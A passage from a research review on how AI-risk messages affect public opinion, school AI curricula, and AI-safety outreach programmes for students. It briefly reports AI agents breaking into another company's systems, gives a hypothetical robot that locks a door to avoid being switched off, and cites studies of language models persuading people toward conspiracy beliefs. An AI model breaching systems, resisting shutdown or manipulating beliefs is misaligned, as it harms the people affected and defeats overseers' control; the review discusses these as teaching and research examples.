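Older experiments measured opinions of AI in general. *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* reports one with a nationally representative American sample. Participants who read a text presenting AI as social progress supported AI more than those who read one comparing it to Pandora's box. Pictures of menacing AIs from films had no effect by themselves. Obozintsev compared the same two ways of presenting AI among students at an American university, in the only one of these experiments designed around a student sample.

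### Tests of which message people prefer

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) showed 1,063 American adults random sets of four messages and asked which was the most compelling and which the least. Each person did this 15 times. The 18 messages covered jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk.

Messages about jobs and children did best, and those about existential risk did worst overall. Among people aged 18 to 24, however, existential risk ranked fourth of six, which contradicts the claim in the paper's summary that it came last "across all demographics". That ranking is uncertain because the sample probably included only about 130 people of that age, if it matched the adult population.

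Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that existential risk is an ineffective theme for engaging the public. They argue that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and struggle to relate to dangers unconnected to their own lives. The message test measured none of these mechanisms. Johanna's experiment is also some evidence against the claim that people dismiss frightening messages, because her frightening article raised both readers' perception of the risk and their stated intention to look for more information.

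Both results can be true, because a message about extinction can raise someone's estimate of the risk from 5% to 10% and still seem less compelling than one about losing their job. The ranking is relative, so existential risk could come last even if every message made people more likely to sign a petition. Two of the four authors work for the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public on AI risk, so it has an interest in finding the most effective message and no obvious interest in playing extinction down.

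Newer message tests have similar limits. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in July and August 2026 where conservative and liberal men and women reacted to messages on AI risk. Engagious recommends starting with current problems such as jobs and harm to children, then describing how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and finally raising future catastrophes. In a dial test, participants typically turn a dial up or down as they listen, which shows how much they like a message at that moment, not whether they believe it afterwards.

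The FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) instead recommends moving away from narratives of inevitable harm. The underlying research involved 8,255 American adults, according to the institute's *Methods Supplement*. But the research aimed to build support for fairer AI, so it is a poor guide to explaining loss of control.

### Do young people react differently?

If the impressionable-years hypothesis is right, warnings should change young adults' views more than older people's. None of the studies of extinction warnings reports a test of this:

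| Study | People | What it reports about age |
|---|---|---|
| Kestin and Soares | 89 | Four undergraduates, no result by age |
| Existential Risk Observatory, two studies | 850 | Planned to examine age in the first, but the summaries give no result |
| Hoes and Gilardi | 10,800 | No result by age |
| Johanna | 1,200 | Older people were more likely to support a pause |
| Hou and colleagues | 815 | 29% under 30, no result by age in the main text |
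| Trippenbach and colleagues | 1,063 | Existential risk ranked fourth of six at ages 18–24 |

Johanna's result shows who supports a pause, but it doesn't show whose minds the articles changed. Hou and colleagues had 239 participants under 30, but if they were spread evenly across the packets, only about 28 read the Doomsday packet.

Studies need to be large to detect differences by age. If half of a sample is young and half is older, detecting a difference between the effects on the two halves takes about four times as many people as detecting an average effect of the same size, because each half has its own margin of error. Hoes and Gilardi have published the data from their experiments, which may be large enough, so another researcher could look for such a difference if the files include participants' ages.

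### Changing a belief and improving understanding

Suppose two 16-year-olds hear the same talk. Tom raises his estimate of the probability of AI catastrophe from 5% to 40% because the speaker seemed clever and worried. Leah's estimate stays at 5%, but she can now explain why an AI system might resist being switched off and which step of the argument she doubts. Leah learned more, but a survey that measured only their probability estimates would show a large effect on Tom and none on her.

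Kestin and Soares found that people whose estimates rose also tended to become more confident, which they see as a sign of belief updating and greater clarity. But a persuasive bad argument could have the same effect. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) reports experiments in which people named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then talked with an AI randomly assigned to argue for or against it. The conversations typically lasted five to ten minutes, and the AI could raise people's belief in the theory. A rise in belief after a talk therefore doesn't show that the talk was sound or that the listeners understood it. It also doesn't show that the speaker misled them, since people ought to change their minds when they hear a good argument for the first time.

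Researchers could test understanding by asking pupils to write the best case against their own view. A worried pupil might write that developers could catch dangerous behaviour in testing, and a sceptical one that a system might behave well only while it is being tested. Markers should not know which lesson each pupil had. Hou and colleagues gave their participants a reading test, and 97 of the 100 Doomsday readers got at least seven of nine questions right. But the questions covered what the articles said, so a reader could pass without being able to judge whether it was true.

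A person's confidence is well calibrated if the things they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. Nobody can check this for extinction, but pupils could forecast 20 smaller events over the next three months, such as whether a company will release a certain model. One way to score each forecast is to square the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better: a 70% forecast scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not, while a 50% forecast always scores 0.25. The score depends on knowledge as well as calibration, and skill at short-term forecasts may not carry over to long-term risks. Still, it would be a bad sign if a lesson made pupils much more confident without improving their scores.

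A delayed follow-up would show how much of the change in opinion remains once the speaker has gone and there is less pressure to agree. The Existential Risk Observatory cites earlier research suggesting that about half of such effects persist, but it did not test this itself. Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand (2024) found that a conversation with an AI reduced belief in a conspiracy theory by about a fifth, and the reduction had not faded two months later. But people can hold a belief for years without understanding it well, so the follow-up should repeat the question about counterarguments as well as the one about probability.

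*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) gave some people a brief warning before an AI tried to change their views. Resistance alone doesn't prove understanding, because someone who rejects every argument would also resist. It would therefore help to give some participants a deliberately weak argument, since pupils who understand the subject should find it less convincing than a good one.

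### The missing trial

A trial in schools could randomly assign whole classes to a lesson on AI risk or to an equally long lesson on an unrelated topic, such as antibiotic resistance. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) used a similar control, in which a quarter of participants talked to an AI about an irrelevant subject. Another quarter read static information, to test whether conversation had any effect beyond that of the facts. A school trial could also include classes that only read a text about AI risk.

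The number of pupils needed depends on the size of the effect and on how much their answers vary. Suppose the lesson raises the average estimate by six percentage points, about as much as the Harvard event did, and pupils' answers have a standard deviation of 30 points. The number of pupils in each arm (the lesson group or the control group) is then:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 30² ÷ 6² = 392, or about 400

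The 1.96 limits the risk of a false positive to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of this size.

This formula treats pupils as independent, but classmates share a teacher and talk to each other, so their answers tend to be similar. Suppose there are 25 pupils in each class and the within-class correlation is 0.05, meaning that 5% of the variation in answers is between classes. The required number must then be multiplied by:

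1 + (25 − 1) × 0.05 = 2.2

That gives about 862 pupils. Since the trial has to use whole classes, each arm would need 35 classes, or about 870 pupils.

All of these inputs are assumptions. The six points come from adults who chose to attend a talk, and Kestin and Soares don't report a standard deviation. Answers spread evenly from 0% to 100% would have a standard deviation of about 29 points, so 30 may be too high for pupils who mostly give low estimates. The result is sensitive to all three numbers:

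| Assumptions | Pupils per arm | Classes per arm |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 862 | 35 |
| Standard deviation of 20 points | 383 | 16 |
| Within-class correlation of 0.10 | 1,333 | 54 |
| Effect of three points | 3,450 | 138 |

Asking pupils for their estimates before the lesson as well would reduce the sample needed. If pupils' answers before and after the lesson had a correlation of 0.7, adjusting for the first answers could roughly halve the sample, provided those answers also accounted for much of the difference between classes. A follow-up three months later would require extra classes because some pupils would be absent.

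Under the original assumptions, the whole trial would involve 70 classes and about 1,750 pupils. That is less than a sixth of the number of adults in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments. However, recruiting 70 classes and getting consent from schools and parents would be much harder than posting a survey online.

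## School lessons on AI and its long-term risks

Few ready-made school lessons cover the long-term risks of AI. The main frameworks for teaching AI cover bias, privacy, misinformation and jobs, but include almost nothing on whether people could lose control of AI. A few courses introduce AGI or superintelligence, usually briefly. No published evaluation of a school AI course appears to have measured what pupils think about loss of control or extinction.

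### How many pupils learn about AI at school

Many pupils use AI for schoolwork but have had no lessons on it. In *AI Use in Schools Is Quickly Increasing but Guidance Lags Behind* (2025), by the American research institute RAND, 54% of students said they used AI for school, but more than 80% said their teachers had not explicitly taught them how to use it. Only 35% of school district leaders said they gave students any training. In Britain, the online safety organisation Internet Matters reported in *Me, Myself & AI* (2025) that 57% of children had talked about AI with a teacher or their school, but only 18% had done so more than once.

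Neither survey measured how many pupils have had a lesson on how AI works. A pupil who had studied machine learning for a term could truthfully tell RAND that nobody had taught her to use a chatbot for essays, and a British pupil whose only conversation about AI was a warning about cheating would count among the 57%. The share who have had a lesson on humans losing control of AI is presumably tiny.

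Since September 2025, Beijing's schools have had to give every pupil at least eight hours of AI lessons a year.

### What the frameworks include

A framework lists what pupils should know at each age, and education authorities and publishers use it to write courses. Teachers can still cover topics the framework omits, but they are less likely to find them in a textbook.

American schools had little guidance on teaching AI until recently. The 2017 standards of the Computer Science Teachers Association contained two sentences about AI, both for the last two years of high school. In 2018 the association and a society of AI researchers started AI4K12, which organises the subject around five "big ideas". Government Technology's *Advisory Group Promotes 5 Big Ideas in AI for K-12 Schools* lists them: computers perceive the world through sensors; they represent the world and reason about it; they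 learn from data; they need many kinds of knowledge to interact naturally with people; and AI can affect society for good or ill.

AI4K12's *Draft Big Idea 5* (2022) sets out what pupils should learn about the fifth idea at each age. Long-term risk would fit most naturally there, but the document doesn't mention AGI, loss of control or existential risk. The youngest pupils share ten sweets among 15 classmates to find out what unfairness feels like. The oldest write to an elected official about an AI law, with facial recognition, customer data and self-driving cars as the suggested areas for regulation. Pupils aged about 11 to 14 learn that AI systems need to "align" with people's values, but the concern is that designers may overlook some of the people affected, not that a system may develop goals of its own. High school pupils predict how AI will change one part of society "in the short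 and intermediate term". The task leaves out the long term, even though the same entry quotes Amara's Law, which holds that people underestimate a technology's long-run effects.

The closest these lessons come to discussing AGI is on AI4K12's poster, *5 Big Ideas in Artificial Intelligence*. Its fourth idea includes the claim that today's systems "lack the general reasoning and conversational capabilities of even a child". David Touretzky, who leads AI4K12, has acknowledged that this idea needs updating since ChatGPT. A pupil who learned the claim from the poster would have an outdated reason for thinking AGI is far away.

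In June 2026, the European Commission and the OECD published the final version of their framework, *Empowering learners for the age of AI*. Its online version, the AILit Framework, lists 19 competences, each with classroom activities at three levels. None of them mentions AGI, loss of control or existential risk. The nearest wording is that humans "must exercise agency" and preserve their capacity to make autonomous decisions. In the activity closest to the subject, pupils watch videos of self-driving cars and discuss when human judgement should override the algorithm.

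CodeAI, an American education non-profit that has received money from large technology companies, supported the work. That funding doesn't explain the omission well. The companies might prefer lessons that treat AI as a useful tool, but the framework also covers AI's energy use, biased data and chatbots designed to keep people hooked.

One competence in the framework could affect what pupils think about long-term risk, though it doesn't mention the subject. Pupils learn that AI is a "nonhuman tool" and examine phrases such as "AI thinks" to decide which are misleading. This is useful for the teenager on Reddit who thought ChatGPT had got angry. But pupils might wrongly conclude that a tool without human intentions can't work against its users. The framework also covers systems that learn by trial and error, guided by rewards. Such a system can learn to do something its designers didn't want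 if that earns the reward, whether or not it "thinks". So the framework already contains much of what a teacher would need to explain the problem.

The first of the 12 competences in UNESCO's *AI competency framework for students* (2024) is "human agency", under which pupils learn that people should keep control of AI. This is closer to the subject of AI's long-term risks than anything in the other two frameworks, although none of the 12 titles refers to AGI or existential risk. A pupil can also agree that people should keep control of AI without considering how they might lose it.

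PISA, the OECD's international test of 15-year-olds, may be the next influence on what schools teach. KI-Campus' *AI Literacy Framework published by OECD and the European Commission* (2026) notes that the 2029 round will be the first to assess "Media & AI Literacy". In the OECD's outline, pupils will work in a simulated internet with social media and AI tools, and judge whether information is credible. That seems to leave little room for questions about superintelligence. Governments care about their PISA rankings, so schools may concentrate on the skills in the test.

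### Sandwiches, cats and dogs

The best-known AI ethics course for this age group is *An Ethics of Artificial Intelligence Curriculum for Middle School Students* (2019), by Blakeley Payne of the MIT Media Lab. It is for pupils aged about 10 to 14, and MIT tried out the lessons with more than 200 pupils at a school in Pennsylvania. These are its main activities:

| Activity | What pupils do |
|---|---|
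| AI bingo | Spot AI in everyday products and work out what it predicts and from what data |
| Algorithms as opinions | Write instructions for the "best" peanut butter and jelly sandwich |
| Ethical matrix | List the people with an interest in the recipe and what each of them values |
| Training a classifier | Train software to tell cats from dogs |
| Algorithmic bias | Find out why it does worse on dogs, then change the training pictures |
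| YouTube redesign | Decide what YouTube's recommendations should aim for and sketch a new version |

In the cats and dogs exercise, the teacher hands out training pictures with more cats than dogs. Pupils train the software, test it on new pictures and find that it mistakes dogs for cats more often than the reverse. They then choose better pictures and train it again. They learn that the error came from data people selected, and that people can reduce it by selecting different data.

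The sandwich exercise shows pupils that whoever writes the instructions for the "best" sandwich decides what "best" means. One pupil may want the tastiest sandwich and another the quickest to make, while a parent might want the healthiest. Payne then has pupils apply the same idea to YouTube, where the company, advertisers, parents and children have different goals for the recommendations.

None of these activities is about AGI, but the sandwich exercise could lead to a discussion of it. A kitchen robot rewarded for every sandwich it makes might learn to lock the kitchen door, because then nobody could come in and switch it off, even though its designers chose a goal that sounded harmless. Pupils who had spent an hour arguing about what "best" means would probably understand this example quickly. They could also discuss the sceptic's reply that the designers would notice the locked door during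 testing and change the reward.

### Courses that mention superintelligence

The University of Helsinki and the technology company Reaktor launched *Elements of AI*, a free online course, in 2018. It is for the general public rather than schools, but most of it requires only basic mathematics. After an introduction to what AI is, learners solve a puzzle about ferrying a fox, a chicken and some grain across a river by mapping every possible move. The next chapters cover probability, including how a spam filter works, then machine learning and neural networks.

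The last chapter, on AI's implications, describes two disaster scenarios. In one, an AI becomes conscious and turns against humanity, as in *The Terminator*. In the other, an AI without consciousness is told to make paper clips and kills everyone because it needs their resources. The original version of the course called both extremely unlikely. Its first reason was that AI methods are automated reasoning built from principles that people understand, so a superintelligent, conscious mind won't emerge from them by accident. Its second was that an AI that improved itself would face harder and harder problems, which would slow it down.

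The first reason is a weak answer to the paper clip story, which doesn't involve consciousness. People can also understand how a system was trained without being able to predict what it will do. The second reason is better, because progress in many fields does get harder over time. But it is only an argument against a sudden explosion of intelligence, and people could also lose control of a system that had improved gradually.

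Unlike the school frameworks, *Elements of AI* at least states the worry about AI's long-term risks before rejecting it. However, it gives only the sceptical side, and learners who have just spent weeks on its technical chapters have good reason to trust its conclusion.

Skill Struck, an American company that sells computing courses, offers a single lesson of 35 to 50 minutes called *Grades 9-12 Types of AI Course Lesson Plan*. Each pupil names a robot or AI from a film and explains, using what they know about AI, whether today's technology could produce it. They compare answers in pairs, and the class votes on whether each example is realistic. The materials include a video about narrow AI (which handles a limited range of tasks), general AI and superintelligence.

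The exercise teaches pupils to compare a fictional machine with what real systems can do, and to justify their answer. But it covers only current AI, so it needs frequent updating. In 2023 a class could reasonably have voted that an AI breaking into another company's computers was unrealistic. By August 2026 OpenAI had published a report on its own agents doing so. Asking pupils what would have to be true for the film's story to happen, and which of those things they doubt, would stay useful for longer.

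Other material mostly defines terms without explaining why people worry about advanced AI. The Colorado Education Initiative's *Future-Ready Colorado* (2025), a guide for teachers, lists the ability to tell narrow AI from general AI among the skills pupils should learn. TOK Resource, a website for teachers of the International Baccalaureate's theory of knowledge course, describes AGI as "still hypothetical" and usefully explains that the concept doesn't require consciousness.

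### What the evaluations measured

The best evaluation of a comparable course is *An Effectiveness Study of Teacher-Led AI Literacy Curriculum in K-12 Classrooms* (2024), by Helen Zhang, Irene Lee and Katherine Moore. It compared 89 American middle school pupils who took an AI course during normal school hours with 69 who did not. Both groups took the same tests before and after. The pupils who took the course gained a better understanding of AI concepts, and their attitudes to AI and its effect on their future careers became more positive than those of the comparison group.

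The students had taken a version of Developing AI Literacy, a course that combines technical concepts, ethics and careers. An earlier study evaluated a 30-hour online version, which about 30 children aged 10 to 14 took in the summer of 2020. Most came to understand basic ideas such as how a system learns from labelled examples, and many could explain how to reduce bias. That study had no control group, so the later one is much better evidence that the course made the difference. But the later study did not assign classes randomly, and the teachers who taught the course may have been unusually keen on it.

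In Hong Kong, Thomas Chiu and colleagues (2022) evaluated a secondary school AI curriculum by giving 335 pupils questionnaires before and after it. Afterwards, the pupils reported feeling more competent and having a more positive attitude to learning about AI. These self-reports may not reflect actual competence, and without a comparison group, some of the change could have come from other sources.

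None of these evaluations reports pupils' views on long-term risk. Even if Zhang, Lee and Moore had asked for the probability of an AI catastrophe, their study would probably have been too small to detect a typical change. With groups of 89 and 69 pupils and a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, it would have had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 13 points, which is larger than the average change in most of the adult experiments.

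Counting positive attitudes to AI as a success is also a problem. A good lesson on loss of control might leave some pupils more worried for sound reasons, and the evaluation would count that as a failure.

### The case for and against

One argument for teaching about AI's long-term risks is that pupils will come across the subject anyway, through films, clips and chatbots, and should learn to judge it with a teacher's help. This is partly true, but teenagers seldom bring up AI takeover themselves, so for many of them the lesson could be their first serious encounter with the idea. Supporters can reply that schools normally teach things few pupils ask about, such as the causes of the First World War.

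A stronger argument is that the risk concerns pupils' future. A pupil who is 14 in 2026 will be 38 in 2050, and will be able to vote on AI policy long before then. This is a good reason to consider teaching the topic, but it doesn't settle how much time to give it, because pensions and antibiotic resistance also concern their future.

The most obvious argument against such lessons is that experts disagree. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median estimate of the chance of catastrophe was 5%, but between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the wording, put the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction at 10% or more. Only about 15% of the researchers invited took part, and expertise in building AI may not make someone good at forecasting its effects. Still, the range of answers shows that it would be wrong to tell pupils either that experts expect AI to kill everyone or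 that no serious researcher is worried.

Disagreement may be a reason to teach the subject, as long as teachers present it as open. The philosopher Michael Hand argued in *What Should We Teach as Controversial?* (2008) that teachers should leave a question open when people can reasonably hold opposing views on it. By that standard, teachers should clearly leave open the question of how likely an AI catastrophe is. Pupils can't judge most of the technical claims themselves, but they can learn which claims each side depends on and what evidence would count against them.

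The lack of teacher training is a more serious objection. The Center for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy group, reported in 2025 that only 48% of teachers had received any training on AI from their school or district. Lessons on climate change show what can go wrong. Eric Plutzer and colleagues (2016) surveyed 1,500 American science teachers and found that fewer than half knew how large the scientific consensus on human-caused warming was. About 30% told pupils that recent warming was probably natural. AI risk would be harder to teach, since there is no such consensus on it and the technology changes every few months.

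A ready-made lesson would help, but who writes it matters. A company that sells AI and an organisation that campaigns against superintelligence would both have an interest in its content. It would be safer for a sceptic and a worried researcher to write it together, each checking that the other had stated their case fairly.

Some critics fear that teaching about extinction would take class time away from present harms. How much this matters depends on how many hours a school has for AI. Beijing's minimum of eight hours a year leaves room for both, since one 45-minute lesson on extinction would take up about 9% of one year's AI teaching, or 1.6% over six years. A school with only one AI lesson a year should probably spend it on deepfakes and unreliable answers, which pupils already have to deal with.

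### Rules on balance

The last common objection is that lessons on AI risk could become partisan. In the United States, opinion on the subject does not yet divide neatly by party, at least on jobs, where the Harvard poll found only a small gap between Democrats and Republicans. That could change quickly if the parties adopt opposing policies on advanced AI.

In England, section 406 of the Education Act 1996 forbids schools to promote partisan political views in teaching. Section 407 requires the local authority, governing body and head teacher to take reasonably practicable steps to ensure that pupils get "a balanced presentation of opposing views" when political issues come up. This duty also covers clubs and other activities that the school organises. Academies, which are state-funded but independent of local authorities, have similar duties under separate regulations.

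The leading case suggests that balance doesn't require equal time. In 2007 Stewart Dimmock, a school governor, went to court over the government's plan to send Al Gore's climate film *An Inconvenient Truth* to every secondary school in England. The judge, Michael Burton, interpreted "balanced" to mean "nothing more than fair and dispassionate". He found nine statements in the film that went beyond mainstream science, but allowed schools to show it with guidance notes that put those statements in context.

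Government guidance from 2022 distinguishes scientific facts about climate change from the political question of what to do about it. A similar distinction would work for AI, but less neatly, because so much of the science is uncertain. How a system learns from rewards is a technical matter, while whether governments should halt the development of superintelligence is clearly a political one. A teacher would get into trouble for asking pupils to sign a petition for a halt.

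German teachers follow a similar principle, the Beutelsbach Consensus of 1976, which also covers disagreements among scientists. Under it, teachers must not overwhelm pupils with their own opinion, and anything that is controversial in science or politics must also appear controversial in class. Showing only the last chapter of *Elements of AI*, or only Soares's talk, would therefore fall short, but a teacher would meet the standard by showing both and then asking the class which step of each argument was weakest.

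## Summer programmes, online courses and university groups for AI safety

Summer camps, online courses and university clubs try to interest able students in AI safety and help them make a career of it. Two closely linked online programmes, Leaf and Non-Trivial, received more than 11,000 applications in 2026. Students generally like these programmes, and some alumni now work in the field, but there is much less evidence that the programmes caused them to work there.

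### Camps for gifted mathematicians

The founders of the SPARC summer camp thought AI was more likely to turn out well if thoughtful, broad-minded people built it. According to the Future of Life Institute, SPARC held more than ten classes on machine learning, AI safety and existential risk in 2016 and 2017. Instructors also taught effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time and now puts much of its effort into AI risk. The camp's director, Yan Zhang, said they "don't push the students" to join it.

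In *SPARC Applications Are Now Live!*, a former student says more bluntly that the camp's founders wanted to get mathematics students interested in effective altruism and AI alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), though the focus has since broadened. Both accounts could be true, because organisers can hope students will choose a particular career without pressing them to.

SPARC has run every year since 2012. In a 2026 appeal for donations, SPARC describes its programme as a free ten-day camp for about 30 students, with classes on causal inference, financial markets, topology and AI safety. Staff who have worked at MATS and BlueDot Impact, two organisations that train people for AI safety work, teach the AI safety classes. The camp costs $100,000 to $150,000 a year, or up to about $450 per student per day.

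*Apply to ESPR and PAIR 2026, Rationality and AI Camps* describes two similar camps held in Somerset, England, in summer 2026: the European Summer Program on Rationality (ESPR), for ages 16 to 19, and the Program on AI and Reasoning (PAIR), for ages 16 to 21. Each lasted 11 days and was free, including meals and lodging. In 2018 the Future of Life Institute called ESPR "explicitly focused on AI risk", but AI is now one of its listed topics, alongside game theory, cryptography, logic and cognitive science. PAIR compares the workings of AI systems with mathematical theories of the human mind.

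### Workshops for whole classes

Students for High-Impact Charity (SHIC) tried to reach as many school pupils as it could. It taught effective altruism in general rather than AI in particular. In 2018 its instructors visited schools around Vancouver, where pupils compared three or four charities and chose one to receive a donation. In the longer workshops, pupils also discussed which global problems and careers to prioritise.

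Teachers liked the workshops, and pupils' survey answers moved in the direction SHIC wanted. In *Students for High-Impact Charity*, Bullock, Low and colleagues (2018) compared the answers 168 pupils gave before and immediately after a workshop of three to five hours. Answers to most questions changed slightly, but pupils became no more likely to say they planned a career that would do as much good as possible.

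One reader noticed that agreement with the statement "I currently eat less meat than I used to for ethical reasons" had risen by nearly half a point on a six-point scale. Pupils can't have changed their diets during a workshop, so some were probably stating an intention or giving the answer they thought the instructors wanted. Bullock and colleagues accepted that both explanations were likely.

SHIC then looked at what pupils did, and the results were much worse. Bullock and Low report in *SHIC Will Suspend Outreach Operations* that the workshops reached 2,580 people in 2018. SHIC sent 508 invitations to an advanced workshop. Seventeen pupils expressed interest, five came, and two of those came to the next one. Only 37 of the 388 pupils who received a follow-up survey three months later started it. SHIC suspended its workshops in 2019.

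Other school outreach did no better. *High School EA Outreach* (Low, 2019) collected reports from about a dozen people who had taught effective altruism to pupils aged 13 to 18. One of them, Brenton Mayer, added up the results and found that more than five years of full-time work had led three students to join a university group or change career plans when they otherwise would not have. Another 10 to 20 had started a fundraiser or eaten less meat. Mayer thought this was poor compared with running a university group.

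Baxter Bullock, who helped found SHIC, wrote that it had stopped because the people running it couldn't see its impact, not because they thought it had none. Someone commenting on the suspension similarly argued that missing evidence of success is not evidence of failure. That is a fair point about the pupils who never answered the survey, but it is less convincing about the advanced workshops. SHIC had called continued engagement its most important measure, and about 99% of the workshop invitations did not lead to anyone attending.

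Many pupils reached by the outreach thought human extinction was much more likely than specialists did. The presenters therefore suspected that their lessons on extinction were more reassuring than disturbing, but they don't seem to have tested this.

Low concluded that outreach might work better as a longer programme for highly promising students who applied to join. Other organisers soon started such programmes.

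### Atlas, Non-Trivial and Leaf

The Atlas Fellowship was the most lavish of these programmes. Its launch notice, *High schoolers can apply to the Atlas Fellowship*, offered about 100 students aged 14 to 19 a $50,000 scholarship and a free summer programme. In its guide for people publicising the scheme, Atlas Fellowship (2022) promised $500 to anyone who nominated a successful applicant. More than 4,000 people applied, according to *Saving Everyone, Everywhere, Across Space and Time* (2026), an article by University of Pennsylvania students in 34th Street Magazine. Atlas chose 111 fellows from 18 countries and taught them in five 11-day sessions in Berkeley, California.

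One of them, Evan Osgood, told the magazine that he had bet in an economy based on paper clips and heard AI alignment researchers describe their work. He left convinced that alignment was a serious problem. He now studies prompt injection, a way of attacking a language model through the text it reads.

In its second year Atlas cut the scholarship to $10,000. The announcement, also titled *High schoolers can apply to the Atlas Fellowship*, listed reasoning, markets and mathematical modelling as core subjects and the risk from AGI as an elective. One question on the written application was whether aliens would be more likely to enjoy the taste of our food or the sound of our music.

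Atlas was well funded for its size. Open Philanthropy recommended a first grant of $5 million and later added $1.8 million. Good Ventures' *Atlas Fellowship* (2023) records another $2 million. According to EA Forum's *Atlas Fellowship*, the FTX Future Fund, cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried's charity, gave $5 million. These grants total $13.8 million for at most about 210 fellows, or about $65,000 each if Atlas spent it all, which it may not have done.

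Atlas then closed. In the Atlas Fellowship's *November 2023 Update* (2023), co-founder Jonas gave three reasons: funders were unlikely to support the growth he had hoped for, the programme had helped students less than he had expected, and he and other staff thought they could do more good by working directly on AI safety.

Non-Trivial and Leaf are cheaper because they teach online. The job advertisement *Two positions at Non-Trivial* says the organisation wants to build a community to solve the world's most pressing problems, "which we believe are currently existential risks like advanced AI". *Online incubator with mentorship* explains that students aged 14 to 19 take a four-week course in research skills and can then compete for an eight-week summer fellowship. During the fellowship they work on a research, policy or business project with a mentor.

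Leaf runs five-week courses with weekly discussion calls, problem sheets and a project. One, "Dilemmas and Dangers in AI", is about AI risk, and the others approach global problems through mathematics, biology or history. *Dilemmas and dangers in AI*, an advertisement for British pupils on STEM Learning's website, promised talks by people working on existential risks, tutorials in the style of Oxford and Cambridge, and help with university applications. Some applicants may have come mainly for the tutorials and application help.

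In early 2024, Leaf's course "The Mathematics of Morality" received five times as many applications as its AI course, according to *Lessons from two years of talent search pilots* (Harris, 2024), which Harris wrote while he was Leaf's managing director. This fits with how rarely teenagers bring up AI risk themselves, although the mathematics course may have sounded more useful to someone applying for a mathematics degree.

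The two organisations have now merged legally but still run separate programmes. They published their 2026 figures in *Help us find and support the world's most talented*:

| Programme | Applied | Accepted | Finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Trivial, research course | 3,823 | 532 | 417 |
| Non-Trivial, summer fellowship | not given | 137 | 125 |
| Leaf, winter | 3,901 | about 437 | 320 |
| Leaf, summer | 3,580 | about 483 | 364 |

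Leaf selects students using puzzles and questions about how they would do good. Its courses used to be free, but parents now pay on a sliding scale. About 40% of students in the winter cohort paid nothing. Tuition slightly exceeded the direct cost of each cohort, but not the full cost of running the organisation. Non-Trivial spent about $300,000 on its two programmes, or $2,400 for each student who finished the fellowship.

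### How a university group works

A university AI safety group usually starts newcomers in a discussion group, then helps those who stay interested to begin research or find a job. At Georgia Tech, the *AI Safety Fellowship Application* offers bachelor's, master's and PhD students six weeks of discussions about open problems in AI alignment, for an hour and a half each week. Each participant also completes a project, which can be anything from a blog post to a paper for an academic workshop.

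Applicants attach a résumé, list their experience in subjects such as linear algebra and machine learning, and name the AI risks they consider most important. They also say how much money they would hypothetically bet on being able to attend at least four of the six weeks, which is a clever way to make busy students think about whether they will turn up. The six weeks total nine hours, compared with the 25 or more that Leaf says its winter students put in to earn a certificate.

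*How elite schools like Stanford became fixated on the AI apocalypse* (Anchorage Daily News, 2023), a Washington Post investigation, reported that AI safety groups had started at some 20 universities in the United States and Europe in about a year and a half, including Harvard, MIT and Georgia Tech. Members read recent alignment papers, received free copies of books such as *The Precipice* and compared their estimates of the chance that advanced AI would end badly. Many groups used AI Safety Fundamentals, a curriculum developed by an OpenAI employee.

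The most detailed case in the article is Stanford AI Alignment, which Gabriel Mukobi helped start in summer 2022. Mukobi was sceptical when he first heard that AI could wipe out humanity. He later joined Stanford's effective altruism club, and rapid progress in AI made the warnings seem more plausible to him. In the blog post announcing his group, he compared it to a tree, with a broad set of students as the soil and the most promising as the roots, who would rise through the trunk into AI safety work. By mid-2023, about 100 students had completed the group's introductory or intermediate discussions, and its seminar counted for course credit.

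Open Philanthropy paid for much of this. In 2016 it began building what the article calls a pipeline of young people who would join top companies and press for change from inside. By 2023 its university fellowship offered student leaders up to $80,000 a year, and up to $100,000 for group expenses.

A member of Open Philanthropy's staff replied that most grants were far smaller than those maximums, and that only someone organising full-time in an expensive city might get $80,000. One American organiser's budget came to about $7,500, for food, books, online services and an annual retreat. The staff member also said that student groups and courses accounted for under 5% of the nearly half a billion dollars that the article mentioned, which could still be almost $25 million over eight years.

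Even a group with funding can end up with nobody to run it if it succeeds in moving its best members into the field. When Hazem Hassan arrived at the University of Pennsylvania, the effective altruism club's online chat was empty because the previous organisers had graduated or taken leave to work on AI safety.

After a reading group, many students move on to a paid research fellowship. ERA's *Our Summer 2026 Fellows* lists an undergraduate at the University of Warwick who was studying how reinforcement learning affects the cost of training AI across many sites. He was also vice-president of Warwick's effective altruism group and led discussions for Leaf and Non-Trivial. AI companies offer such fellowships too. OpenAI (2026) announced one for outside researchers, running from September 2026 to February 2027.

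### Do the programmes change careers?

Leaf and Non-Trivial say they have traced what more than 500 recent alumni did next. Over 40 had a named role in an organisation working on effective altruism or AI safety. More than half of those who reported their university were at an Ivy League or global top-ten institution. Other alumni had published research or won olympiad medals.

Forty out of 500 is a lot for a small field, but the number of untraced alumni is unclear. The 40 also include organisers of university groups and people at the campaign groups Encode and PauseAI, so not all of them are AI safety researchers. In 2026 the two programmes also employed 42 young adults, many of whom used the experience to find work at similar organisations.

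Self-selection would make a programme's effect hard to measure even with a complete list of alumni careers. Suppose a camp accepts 100 teenagers and ten years later 30 of them work on AI safety, compared with perhaps 1% of equally able teenagers elsewhere. If 25 of the 100 were already so interested that they would have entered the field anyway, the camp added only five people, although the comparison makes its effect look much larger.

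If the camp costs as much per student as Non-Trivial's fellowship, the cost of each additional person in the field depends heavily on a number that the organisers can't see:

| Would have entered anyway | Added by the camp | Cost per person added |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 100 | 29 | $8,300 |
| 15 of 100 | 15 | $16,000 |
| 25 of 100 | 5 | $48,000 |
| 29 of 100 | 1 | $240,000 |

The organisers would report the same 30% in every row.

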